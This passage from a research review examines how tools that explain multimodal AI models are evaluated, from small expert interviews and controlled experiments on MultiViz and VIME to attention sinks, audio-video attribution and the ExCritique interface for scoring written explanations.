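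They were also surprised that only three evaluations were insight-based. In these, users report each thing they discover, and the researchers turn the reports into numbers, such as a count. Khayat and colleagues found no high risks in this method, and it needs no answer key. A raw count would score ten trivial observations above one real fault, so someone would still have to judge the insights.

### What designers say to their critics

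Reviewers often object to these small evaluations. Wu and colleagues collected 257 instances of criticism of 36 types, seven of which concern evaluation. This table gives replies from the researchers they interviewed, and the last column compares the M2Lens paper with each reply.

| Criticism | Reply | M2Lens |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation is incomplete | Combine several methods, because one can't cover a complex system | Case studies and interviews, but from the same sessions |
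| The method is unclear | Describe the participants, the procedure and the analysis of their answers | Describes the participants and procedure, but not the analysis |
| The test is unrealistic | Use real users and real data, if possible in their normal work | Real specialists and data, but models that the team chose |
| There is no comparison with another approach | Fair rivals, shared tasks and open code are scarce, so try an early prototype or remove parts of the system | None |
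| There are no measurements | Questionnaires from a few people mean little, so record logs, mouse movements or eye movements | None of people's performance |
| The insights are doubtful or not new | Ask domain experts how good the insights are and what they add | The experts who had the insights also judged them |
| The use of expert feedback is unclear | Analyse it systematically and look for lessons, since praise alone may be cherry-picked | Reports complaints and requests as well as praise |

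Most of the replies accept the criticism and propose a remedy. The main defence is that fair comparisons are hard to find. This is often true, but M2Lens could have been compared fairly with its experts' usual approach, without using anyone else's code.

Interaction logs would be easy to collect, and researchers could use them to check what people say in interviews. Wu and colleagues suggest borrowing a software-testing method in which engineers look for parts of a program that nobody uses. For M2Lens, a record of clicks could have shown whether the two experts who found the Instance View complex struggled with all of it or ignored most of it.

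The researchers disagreed about whether expert interviews are a meaningful test, and ten of them called evaluation a grand challenge for the field. One remarked that many systems never reach real use because they are too complicated to understand. If so, approval in an interview doesn't predict adoption well. Sedlmair and colleagues had already warned in 2012 that users need to like a system, but that their liking it doesn't validate it.

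Wu and colleagues build such systems themselves, as do the researchers they interviewed, some of whom they recruited through personal contacts. Because reviews are confidential, they asked the researchers to paraphrase the ones they had received, so their list records the criticism as the designers remember it. The people the systems are built for did not contribute to the list, though Wu and colleagues hope to interview some of them later.

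### Can a small study be rigorous in its own way?

The critics assume that an evaluation should give the same result whoever runs it. Meyer and Dykes (2019), in *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study*, question this assumption for projects in which researchers design a system together with experts. They argue that the designers' own interests and experience shape both the problem and the solution, so another team could never repeat the project exactly. Social scientists who study people in their everyday settings face the same difficulty, and they have developed other standards for good work. Drawing on these, Meyer and Dykes propose six criteria:

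- **Informed:** the researchers know the existing designs, methods and theories.
- **Reflexive:** they examine how their own assumptions and presence affect the study.
- **Abundant:** they collect plenty of detail, spend enough time, hear many voices and try many designs.
- **Plausible:** their evidence supports their interpretations.
- **Resonant:** their work means something to people outside the project.
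- **Transparent:** readers can see how they arrived at their claims.

They don't expect any single study to meet all six. They also set no minimum number of participants, because what counts as enough depends on the study. Three interviews could be rigorous by these standards if the researchers reported them in depth.

The M2Lens paper does well on being informed, since the team had surveyed earlier tools and spent five months with a specialist. It does less well on abundance, because Wang and colleagues summarise three sessions in three paragraphs and mostly report points of agreement. They don't discuss how their own presence may have affected the answers. To examine this, Meyer and Dykes recommend that researchers keep diaries of their hunches and surprises, and talk to a "critical friend", a colleague who challenges their interpretations. Either would take less work than another round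 of interviews, but neither would add a fourth expert's opinion.

These standards don't remove the need for experiments. Meyer and Dykes accept that controlled studies suit many questions about perception and computation, but they object to judging either kind of research by the rules of the other. A team that wants credit for a rich account of three people's experience can't also use it to show that its system works better than the alternatives. That is a causal claim, and Zhang argues that interviews can't support it because they don't control for other possible causes of the result.

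Meyer and Dykes suggest that researchers can better match claims to evidence by stating how widely each claim applies. They give three examples from a project with energy analysts, each needing evidence of a different breadth. The most general is that creativity exercises help to produce good designs. A narrower one is the idea of "data sculpting", in which people shape the output of an energy model by hand on the screen. The most specific is a program that uses this idea to compare and schedule household appliances.

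The M2Lens interviews support narrow claims quite well, such as what one engineer or one language researcher got out of a single session. The paper's broader claim is that the system helps users gain deep insights into multimodal models, but the interviews support this only for people much like the three participants.

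## What do controlled experiments and long-term studies add?

In a controlled experiment, people do the same task under different conditions, so researchers can trace differences in the results to the conditions. In a long-term study, researchers follow a few experts for weeks or months as they use a system for their own work. Both take more effort than an interview, and designers of visual analytics systems seldom run either. MultiViz is a partial exception, because Liang and colleagues tested it in three experiments with people.

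### Predicting a model's answers

The largest of the three was a model simulation, in which people predict a model's output from its explanation. It covered LXMERT, which answers questions about images; MulT, which classified the sentiment of CMU-MOSEI clips only as positive or negative; and LRTF, which assigns a film to a genre from its poster and plot summary.

An experiment on MultiViz divided 15 people into five groups of three. The first group saw only which parts of each modality mattered on their own. Each later group saw everything the previous group saw, plus one more stage of MultiViz. For each model, every person judged 20 cases, choosing from a list of possible answers.

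| What the group saw | Image questions | Film genres | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each modality's separate effects | 55.0 ± 0.0 (0.39) | 50.0 ± 13.2 (0.34) | 71.7 ± 17.6 (0.39) |
| + interactions between modalities | 65.0 ± 5.0 (0.50) | 53.7 ± 7.6 (0.51) | 76.7 ± 10.4 (0.45) |
| + what raised the top internal features in this case | 61.7 ± 7.6 (0.57) | 56.7 ± 7.6 (0.59) | 78.3 ± 2.9 (0.42) |
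| + other cases where those features were high | 71.7 ± 15.3 (0.61) | 61.7 ± 7.6 (0.43) | 100.0 ± 0.0 (1.00) |
| + the features' weights (all of MultiViz) | 81.7 ± 2.9 (0.86) | 65.0 ± 5.0 (0.60) | 100.0 ± 0.0 (1.00) |
| Random guessing | 25 to 28 | 10 | 50 |

Each cell gives the average percentage of correct predictions and the standard deviation of the three people's scores. The number in brackets is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The chance levels differ because people chose among ten genres, two sentiments, and four options for most image questions, though a couple of those had two.

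Liang and colleagues report 15 participants in one place and 21 in another; the larger figure includes two extra groups of three who saw other combinations of stages. People who saw only the weights of the internal features and what caused those features in the case at hand predicted 51.7% of the answers. People who saw the weights and similar cases predicted 71.7%. The similar cases therefore seem to be the most useful part of MultiViz, which also fits the jump to 100% on sentiment.

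Each person judged 20 cases, so every score is a multiple of 5%, and the individual scores can often be worked out from the averages and standard deviations. (The reported average of 53.7% is presumably a misprint for 53.3%, since three such scores can't average 53.7%.) On the image questions, the three people with all of MultiViz scored 80%, 80% and 85%, while everyone in the first group scored 55%. Luck in who joined which group is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The benefit of the last stage, the weights, is less certain. The group without them scored 55%, 75% and 85%, so its best member matched the top score in the group that had them, and most of the ten-point gain in the average came from one low scorer. On film genres, even the scores of the first and last groups overlapped.

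In a follow-up with 100 image questions, people who had all of MultiViz scored 80%. This shows that 20 questions were enough to measure their performance, but it doesn't make up for having only three people in each group.

### What the scores leave open

MultiViz built its displays around the answer that people had to predict. For the image questions, it chose similar cases using the internal features that weighed most towards LXMERT's answer. If it does the same for a sentiment model and all the similar clips are strongly positive, a person can guess "positive" without understanding how the model reached it. The experiment shows that the displays convey a model's answer. A harder test would have people study some explained cases and then predict the model's answers to new ones without explanations.

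The study also had no group without explanations. Someone who ignored the highlights and just answered the question about the image would match LXMERT whenever LXMERT was right. Liang and colleagues say people could predict the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, but they don't report separate results for each. They also cite an earlier study in which explanations of an image-question model did not make its answers more predictable to people, so a group without explanations would have been a useful check.

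The participants were unpaid volunteers who had, or were studying for, a bachelor's degree in science or technology and knew at least the basics of machine learning. An instructor first taught them to read each display. The participants resemble junior developers more than the psychologists or market researchers who might use a sentiment model. The experiment took a modest 35 hours of their time for 900 predictions, or a little over two minutes per prediction. A group without explanations would have added only a few hours.

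### Confidence and agreement without an answer key

The other two experiments measured how confident people were and how often they agreed. In one, 15 people described what internal features of LXMERT stood for. In the other, ten people per model sorted that model's errors by cause. The possible causes were failing to perceive something in one modality, failing to connect the modalities, and reaching the wrong answer despite perceiving and connecting everything correctly.

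| Task | What people saw | Confidence (1 to 5) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming features | One case, with highlights | 1.74 | 0.18 |
| | + similar cases, without highlights | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| | + highlights on the similar cases | 4.50 | 0.69 |
| Sorting LXMERT's errors | The case, the right answer and the model's answer | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| | All of MultiViz | 4.21 | 0.60 |
| Sorting a simpler model's errors | The case, the right answer and the model's answer | 2.72 | 0.05 |
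| | All of MultiViz | 4.12 | 0.67 |

The paper's main text gives 20 cases for each test, but the appendix describes 12 features, 23 errors by LXMERT and 10 by the simpler model. The researchers grouped the 180 names people wrote into 29 concepts, so that "clothes" and "things to wear" counted as the same answer. The five people with all the highlights agreed completely on 7 of the 12 features.

Liang and colleagues measured confidence and agreement because nobody knows the true meaning of a feature or the true cause of each error. But people may agree on a wrong answer, as in the test of DIME. MultiViz pointed the researchers themselves to the wrong stage when they investigated LXMERT's trouble with blue. A better test for the features would be to give each feature's name to someone new, ask which unseen cases should activate it, and check those predictions against the network's activations.

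One part of the display can be checked against known answers, because CLEVR, the dataset of computer-drawn scenes used with the simpler model, records the position of every object. Liang and colleagues took 52 phrases that each referred to one object and checked whether the second-order gradient highlighted that object. For MDETR, which answers 99.5% of CLEVR questions correctly, the right object was the most strongly highlighted in 55.8% of cases and among the top two in 80.7%. For the simpler model, which answers 68.5% correctly, the figures were 21.2% and 32.7%.

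They conclude that the highlights reflect what a model does, since the better model's highlights were better. But if MDETR really connected every phrase to its object, the top two highlights missed the connection about one time in five. In those cases, someone sorting errors would blame the connection between modalities when the fault was elsewhere. People attributed six of the simpler model's ten errors to this cause, and the experiment can't show how many of those attributions were wrong.

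### Comparing a system with a rival tool

The people who sorted errors without MultiViz had almost no information to work with, so beating them was easy. A stricter experiment compares a system with another tool made for the same job. In *VIME* (2024), Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues compared their system with Google's What-If Tool, which lets people edit a model's inputs and see how its output changes. VIME uses a Sankey diagram to show models that make predictions over a sequence of steps. One such model predicted whether a driver was aggressive from the car's movements through a junction. Another forecast how well people with multiple sclerosis would function at the end of the day.

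The 14 participants, whom the paper calls machine-learning experts, were graduate students with practical experience of building or using models. None had specialist knowledge of driving or multiple sclerosis. Each recreated the same scenario with both tools, in an order that varied between participants, and then chose one tool for an investigation of their own.

Twelve of the 14 participants chose VIME over the What-If Tool, and one of the other two asked to switch to it. If participants had no preference, a split at least this favourable to VIME would occur less than 1% of the time. Using VIME, participants found that the driving model allowed cars to go from over 50 miles per hour to a standstill within the length of a junction, a case that the training data barely covered. They could reach a single sequence faster with the What-If Tool, because VIME required them to apply one filter after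 another.

The preference for VIME is convincing, but Das Antar and colleagues analysed what people said and did without counting the faults they found. They acknowledge that such counts would have shown the size of VIME's advantage. The What-If Tool was also at a disadvantage. It was not designed for sequences, so the researchers adapted it by adding Shapley values for each step. Designers have every chance to learn what their own system needs, but less reason to perfect a rival tool they adapt.

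### Does interaction help?

A study can also compare a system with a plainer version of the same information. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looked for mistakes in a language model's reasoning, shown either as ordinary text or in one of several interactive formats. They identified the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% with the text. They were also faster with the graph on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence for interaction because the researchers knew where the faults were.

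Interaction can also make a display harder to use. *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories* (2026) tested three versions of a timeline that explains leukaemia treatment. A redesigned static timeline improved people's answers to questions about the treatment, but an interactive version did not. People spent 32.0 seconds on each question with the interactive version, compared with 25.7 with the static redesign, and felt less confident. The timeline explained a treatment rather than a model, but its readers similarly had to operate a display while trying to understand it.

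The type of user action matters too. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) compared static and interactive explanations of a model that identifies birds in photographs. Participants liked actions that added to an explanation without changing it, but found it overwhelming to edit the photograph and watch the prediction and explanation change. Yet editing helped six participants who had been confused by static explanations reach a more accurate interpretation, a benefit that a test of preferences alone would have missed.

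When people perform poorly with a complex display, an experiment may not show why. Xia and colleagues found that students read scatterplots well but misunderstood the models behind them, and warn that researchers may blame the charts or the interface for errors caused by this misunderstanding. Asking participants a few questions about the model before the main task would help separate these causes.

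### Greater confidence with no gain in accuracy

Several recent experiments measured both confidence and accuracy, which MultiViz's naming and sorting tests could not do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation of that answer. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy. The researchers had told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so most people would have done better by copying its answers.

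People who are more confident can even be less accurate. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations of software agents that learn by trial and error to work out which goal an agent was pursuing. Accuracy rose with confidence for one explanation method, but for another it fell at each higher level of confidence.

Satisfaction ratings can also be misleading. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with explanations that carried no useful information. The group given useful explanations made the smallest errors and improved most between practice and test, while the group given empty ones did worst on both measures. Their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly. Questionnaires like those used for LossLens and MExplore might therefore fail to distinguish useful explanations from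 empty ones.

Explanations can also make people accept mistakes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment with more than 1,500 participants, who accepted an AI system's recommendations more often when it explained them, even when the recommendations were wrong. These experiments mostly concern decisions, whereas a developer looking for faults in MulT has a different task. Still, they give reason to doubt that a rise in confidence from 1.74 to 4.50 shows that people named LXMERT's features correctly.

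### Counting what people discover

An experiment with set tasks can't show whether a system helps people notice things they weren't looking for. *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (Saraiya, North and Duca, 2005) proposed a way to measure this. It defines an insight as a single observation about the data by a participant. Participants explore the data freely, thinking aloud on video, and stop when they feel they will learn nothing more.

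Researchers then review the recordings and note when each insight occurred, whether the person was looking for it, whether it led to a new hypothesis and whether it was correct. A specialist rates each insight's value from 1 to 5, and the rating counts toward the tool's total. An observation that one gene is highly active in one experiment gets one or two points, while one that supports or contradicts a hypothesis gets four or five.

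Saraiya and colleagues had 30 people with at least a bachelor's degree in biology test five tools for studying gene activity. After a 15-minute tutorial, each person used one unfamiliar tool on one of three datasets. Spotfire, a commercial program, produced the most insights overall. GeneSpring had the most features, but two of its six users gave up after about 45 minutes of trying to learn it. HCE produced the fewest insights overall but the most valuable ones on data about influenza viruses. It was also the only tool that led to incorrect insights, probably because two people misread its colours or the way it reordered the data.

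Every 10 to 15 minutes, participants estimated how much of the possible insight they had gained. With Spotfire and GeneSpring, these estimates kept rising after people had stopped making new observations. Saraiya and colleagues suggest that seeing the same data in many views reassured people that they had missed nothing. Matching displays similarly reassured MultiViz's participants. Specialists' insights were no more numerous or valuable than novices', although the groups were small and neither was familiar with the data.

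The method fits M2Lens well. "MulT misreads *not*" would count as an insight, and a language specialist could rate its value and correctness. But coding the insights takes many hours and requires a specialist who isn't also a participant, and participants must be motivated to explore data that isn't theirs. These demands help explain why Khayat and colleagues found so few studies that used the method.

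Two recent studies still use this method and show that it is hard to apply fairly. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026) tested the same interface with and without a language model's suggestions about where to look next. This isolates the effect of the suggestions better than a comparison with a different tool would. Participants recorded only insights they had confirmed themselves from the charts, which keeps out the language model's unchecked claims but not the participants' own mistakes.

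*Semantic Interaction for Narrative Map Sensemaking* (2026) compared a system for arranging news events into a map with a plain timeline. The researchers counted some insights that participants never put into words, inferring them from actions such as removing a biased source. The timeline had only a search function and allowed fewer such actions, so counting inferred insights could favour the map system. The researchers recommend counting these insights separately and note that there is no agreed definition of an insight.

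### Following experts for weeks

Participants in that first insight study spent less than two hours with their tool, while biologists may analyse one dataset for months. *An Insight-Based Longitudinal Study of Visual Analytics* (Saraiya, North and colleagues, 2006) therefore followed an analysis from the raw data to the insights. In the same year, *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (Shneiderman and Plaisant) proposed a more general method, the multi-dimensional in-depth long-term case study.

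The method measures whether experts achieve their own professional goals with a tool. Researchers find three to five experts who have real problems to solve, and agree with each on what would count as success, such as submitting a scientific paper. They record which tool each expert used before and provide training. Over the following weeks or months, they visit regularly, log the experts' use of the software and ask them to keep a diary of problems and discoveries. They encourage experts to go back to an older tool when it suits the task better, so that nobody uses the new one out of politeness.

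In an early example, five people used a data-analysis tool for up to six weeks, with about an hour of contact a week. Two dropped out. The other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made discoveries they considered important, including a link between a gene and body composition. Shneiderman and Plaisant admit that such success is often hard to trace to the software, since colleagues and other work also contribute. The researchers may also contribute by training the experts and changing the tool on request. The evidence is most convincing when interviews, observation and usage logs all point to the same feature.

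This method would have answered questions that the M2Lens interviews left open. Given six weeks, a language researcher could have tried the proposed remedy for double negation and checked whether MulT's errors fell. Systems often don't support this step from insight to action. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) reports that 27.2% of the systems it reviewed helped people understand a model but did not connect that understanding to a change in the model.

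These studies are rare, most obviously because they take so much time and effort. A small study occupies a researcher for weeks and depends on experts who may lose interest, change jobs or find that the tool doesn't suit their data. Shneiderman and Plaisant estimate that a study of whole organisations would need three to ten researchers for one to three years. The prototype must also be reliable enough for experts to use alone. *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, a guide from Shneiderman and Plaisant's laboratory at the University of Maryland, the HCIL, describes a way to avoid this requirement called "chauffeur mode", in which a researcher operates the software while the expert directs the analysis. This saves months of programming, but it can't show whether the expert could use the system unaided.

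The laboratory has shown that such studies are feasible for a doctoral student. Four theses there report 32 in total, from 3 to 13 each, and experts typically worked with the software for one to six weeks. HCIL asks researchers to report failed studies and why they failed.

### Does anyone keep using these systems?

Continued use is a demanding test, because people with their own work to do stop using a tool that doesn't help. The clearest evidence concerns general visualisation software. Shneiderman and Plaisant reported in 2006 that hundreds of researchers at large drug companies used Spotfire, and that treemaps, which are charts of nested rectangles, had 225 users at a transport company and more than 2,500 at a military agency. At the last two organisations, a central office supplied ready-made displays, so the numbers may partly reflect instructions from managers.

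Researchers other than its designers have used the What-If Tool, which helps explain machine-learning models. Das Antar and colleagues cite several of these later studies, including one from 2022 on a model that predicts the eyesight of patients with an age-related eye disease. The tool works with many kinds of model, which makes it easier to adopt than a system built for analyzing sentiment in video clips. But these studies don't show that any of the researchers went on to use it routinely.

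Most papers report only whether users say they intend to keep using a system. Users of *ConceptViz*, the system for naming features inside language models, rated "I will use this system again" 4.67 out of 5 on average at the end of a test session. The number who opened the system a month later would be much better evidence. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, a review of research on interfaces that present explanations, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) find that work on explainable AI often fails to produce systems that people can use in practice.

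The papers on M2Lens and MultiViz report no use beyond the test sessions and the researchers' own analysis. Liang and colleagues published MultiViz's code and data and said they would update the toolkit regularly. Others can therefore use and test it, but someone has to keep adapting it because the models it explains and the software around them change quickly. Research groups seldom get credit for such maintenance, and without it a system can fall out of use even if its first users found it useful.

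## Do these designs work for large multimodal models?

M2Lens explained models that return one number for each clip. A large multimodal model generates text, so an analyst has much more to explain. It produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has its own attributions. The software also splits the input into tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, divides an image into 576 tokens, and a video with sound can take up tens of thousands.

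Outsiders also can't compute MultiViz's second-order gradient for GPT-4o or Gemini, because it requires the models' parameters, which their developers don't publish. Outsiders can change the input and read the output, but they can't inspect the calculation in between.

### From VL-InterpreT to LVLM-Interpret

Nearly all these models are transformers, which use a calculation called attention to update each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads in total. Designers can draw one head's weights for one answer token over the image as a heatmap, called an attention map, so a 25-token answer would give more than 25,000 maps.

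In *VL-InterpreT*, Aflalo, Liu and colleagues (2022) presented what they believed was the first interactive tool for interpreting multimodal transformers. It loads saved results for 100 examples and separates attention within the text, within the image, from text to image, and from image to text. To help users choose which attention heads to inspect, it draws a grid with a cell for every head in every layer, coloured by a statistic such as the average attention between words and image. Clicking a cell opens that head's attention maps. Another view uses t-SNE to show which words and image patches the model represents similarly.

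Aflalo and colleagues demonstrated the tool on KD-VLP, a model that answers questions about images. In a garden scene, they picked the head with the most attention between words and image, and its map for "plants" highlighted the plants. In one of the wrong answers they examined, KD-VLP said a maroon dress was "white", and the map highlighted white feathers. The feathers plausibly explain the error, but the designers didn't test this by recolouring them. The questions and images came from two existing benchmarks, but the designers chose which ones to show and did the analysis themselves, so these are usage scenarios.

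Several of the same researchers later built a version for models that generate text answers, *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024). Users select words in the answer to see the related image regions, or select a region to see the related words. They can also edit the image and ask again. When the designers repainted a man's shirt purple and then green, LLaVA changed its answer to match.

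A photograph of a garbage truck gave a worse result. LLaVA answered that the door was open or closed, whichever the question suggested. The tool's relevance scores, which combine attention with gradients, were higher for the question's words than for the image. But the contradictory answers had already revealed the fault, and a user could get such answers from a model whose parameters are not public.

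### Bright patches that mean little

An attention map can highlight regions that contribute almost nothing to the answer. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that LLaVA's maps had bright patches in the same places whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches, which they called visual attention sinks, were in the background.

A token's key determines how much attention weight it receives, and its value is the information it passes on, so a token with a large weight and a value close to zero passes on very little. Kang and colleagues found that sinks had extremely large numbers in the same few positions of their internal representation as the marker that opens the text, a well-known sink in language models. Blocking attention from the words to the sinks barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens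 lowered it sharply.

Newer models have attention sinks too. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions about small objects whose positions the researchers knew. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention. In seven models, sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image. The researchers then adjusted the sinks' keys to stop them attracting extra attention and ran the models again.

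| Model | Attention on the image held by sinks | Strongest point on the object, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% → 47% of images | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% |

In the first three models, the map changed a great deal but accuracy barely changed. A user who took the original map to show what mattered would have been wrong about most images. The cleaned map is better, but in Pixtral its strongest point still missed the object in 84% of images.

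Gemma-4 is different because most of its layers can use only nearby tokens. Its image sinks replace a text sink that those layers can't reach, and they carry values of ordinary size, so the model does use them. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) also found useful information in sinks that form in the image encoder, which were strongly associated with the main object, such as a cat or a person. Designers therefore can't safely hide every sink.

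*SAGE* (2026) reports that early and final layers tend to focus on the same regions whatever the question, while the focus of the middle layers changes with the question. A tool that shows only the last layer may therefore show the least informative map. A simple safeguard would be to show the maps for two unrelated words side by side. Patches that are bright in both are probably sinks, and covering them and rerunning the model would show whether they affect the output.

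### Tracing words to sound and picture

MALT, which traces the score of each generated word back to video, audio, prompt or earlier text, avoids part of this problem because it uses values as well as weights. Cascone and colleagues compared MALT with attention scores on three models, and MALT agreed more closely with what happened when the researchers removed the sound or the picture.

Researchers asked nine open models for one-sentence captions of 300 videos that together covered 78 kinds of sound event. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, audio contributed more than video to 5% of the words that named the source of a sound, such as "baby", and to 19% of the words that described the sound itself, such as "crying".

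Cascone and colleagues found that video contributed more than audio in total in all nine models, but audio contributed more per token in eight of them. A display that showed only one of these results would mislead users about which modality dominates.

In the best test, Cascone and colleagues swapped the sound within 25 pairs of ten-second clips, producing 50 mismatched videos. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, words for the event on screen received an average of 8.32 points from video and 0.19 from audio. Words for the event in the soundtrack received 0.00 from video and 5.90 from audio. The researchers knew where each event came from, so this is good evidence that the method can tell the sources apart. In all six models that mentioned the heard event often enough to judge, audio contributed more than video to the words for that event.

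However, attributions for generated words can't explain the words a model leaves out. Video-SALMONN 2 Pro mentioned only the event on screen in 39 of the 50 mismatched videos. An analyst checking its captions word by word would see sensible attributions to the video and nothing about the sound they leave out. To reveal such omissions, a display should also list what the recording contains.

Two other results affect how designers should display these numbers. In six of the models, 38% to 88% of the words' scores came from parts of the calculation outside the four sources, such as fixed constants in the network. A stacked bar that left these out would exaggerate the role of the sources. Replacing an input with silence or black frames can also disturb a model in unexpected ways. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, replacing both sound and picture raised the median score of the original words from 106.75 to 129.38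 instead of lowering it.

### The right place on the chart and the wrong answer

Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, examined how models answer questions about charts. They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which reflects the weight's influence on the output, and discarded negative gradients. This produced a heatmap for every word of the question in every layer.

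They used a test of twelve questions designed for people, one per chart, and ran each model ten times. Models had to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. Averaged over the questions, the scores were:

| Model | Correct | Heatmaps available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | No |
| ChartGemma (3 billion parameters) | 58% | Yes |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 41% | Yes |
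| Janus-Pro 1B | 33% | Yes |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 20% | Yes |

The two best models were the only two that the researchers couldn't look inside, and this problem remains even though all six models are now old. Dong and Crisan describe ChartGemma, a model trained specifically on charts, as nearly as good as the closed models. The averages in the table don't support that, although ChartGemma matched the closed models on some questions.

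The heatmaps did help explain some failures. When asked for the average internet speed in Japan, all four open models linked the word "Japan" to its label on the chart, but only ChartGemma highlighted the right bar, and only ChartGemma answered correctly. LLaVA's answer seemed to come from general knowledge rather than the chart.

However, a model could highlight the right area and still answer incorrectly. On a bubble chart of metro systems, ChartGemma highlighted Shanghai, which has the most stations, but answered "Beijing". It also highlighted the right segment of a stacked bar but gave the wrong value. MultiViz had the same limitation with LXMERT, which gave the wrong colours although the highlights were on the right objects.

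Choosing which heatmap to show is difficult. Dong and Crisan printed four layers for a question about Samsung's market share, which has ten words and a question mark, so there would be at least 44 maps to choose from. They thought layer 13 usually showed the clearest link to ChartGemma's answer, but they acknowledge that reading these maps is more art than science. They also compared the maps with marks that people had drawn on the same charts and saw reasonable agreement, but they didn't measure it and had to choose a representative map for each comparison. Someone who can choose from dozens of maps will often find one that resembles the human marks.

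One of their experiments was more convincing because it changed the input. ChartGemma had failed to calculate how much the price of oil rose between April and August. When the researchers told it to find each price and then subtract, the heatmap showed more weight on the two months and the model answered correctly.

### Scoring what a model writes

The alternative is to ask the model to explain its answer in words, as POEM did in 2024. This works with any model that generates text, including closed ones. People without machine-learning training can read the explanations, but a fluent explanation can be false.

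He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, give the example of a photograph taken in the afternoon. A model answered "noon" and cited a clock on a building and the shadows. Someone who couldn't see the photograph, such as a blind user, would probably believe it. The researchers therefore proposed two scores from 0 to 1:

- **Visual Fidelity** is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that hold up. One model turns the claims into yes-or-no questions, and another answers them from the image.
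- **Contrastiveness** measures whether the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives. The software hides the answer words, estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option, and divides the figure for the chosen answer by the total.

In a study where people judged answers without seeing the images, showing a combined score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. But the scores were least informative on the questions closest to the intended use, those in VizWiz, which blind people asked about their own photographs. The gap in the combined score between correct and incorrect answers averaged only 0.06 on VizWiz, compared with 0.30 on a set of general image questions. GPT-4o's wrong answers on VizWiz scored higher on average than its right ones.

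### ExCritique

Scores like these need checking too, and a dataset may contain thousands. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) built a visual interface for examining written explanations and their scores together. They first interviewed five research scientists at large technology companies, two doctoral students and two professors for 30 to 45 minutes each. Three of the nine had not evaluated explanations directly and spoke from related work, such as judging translations.

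All nine said that automated scoring was becoming common, and in industry it was almost always the default. They didn't share a single definition of a good explanation, although five mentioned factual accuracy. They found scores hard to interpret and had no time to read every case. One described the usual practice of reading a sample as "not very satisfactory". Several wanted to see how the scores were distributed before looking at examples.

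The researchers turned these answers into five goals: focus on multiple-choice questions about images, show the distributions of several scores, let users select any slice of the data, present each case in full, and explain how the software calculated each score. To the two existing scores they added Concept Attribution, the share of the relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions. This score describes the explanation's text, not the model's calculation, so it isn't a feature attribution despite its name.

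ExCritique's main view is a map in which each point is a question about an image, with similar images close together. Three charts above the map show the score distributions. Dragging across a chart keeps only the cases in that range, and ready-made filters find combinations such as explanations that mention many relevant things but make false claims about the image. Clicking on a point opens the image, question, answer and explanation, alongside the relevant concepts, the yes-or-no questions with the checking model's answers, and the support for each option. Another view compares several models.

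In one example, a user kept only wrong answers, then chose a range on each of the three charts, which left 11 cases. One question asked which of two solutions had the higher concentration of green particles. The model wrongly answered that they were equal, yet its explanation scored 1.00 for Contrastiveness, the highest possible, which shows that a clearly argued explanation can support a wrong answer.

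Another case shows why it is useful to see how a score was calculated. A model described the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiotic, when the correct answer was competitive. The explanation supported "competitive" at 0.995 and "symbiotic" at 0.915, which gave a score of 0.479 (0.915 divided by the sum of the two). A user who saw only 0.479 might have thought the explanation was vague, but the two figures show that it supported contradictory answers, and the correct one slightly more.

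Hossain and colleagues evaluated ExCritique with 16 people who had experience of machine learning, 12 of them doctoral students. Each person had ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style page, using different data for each, to find faulty explanations or doubtful scores. The spreadsheet contained the same kinds of information, including the working behind each score, and users could sort it, but it lacked the map and the interactive filters.

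| Measure | ExCritique | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged as problems | 2.44 | 1.69 |
| Cases opened | 6.25 | 5.56 |
| "Understanding explanation quality" (median, out of 7) | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| "Understanding the automated scores" (median, out of 7) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Workload (out of 100, lower is better) | 27.0 | 27.8 |

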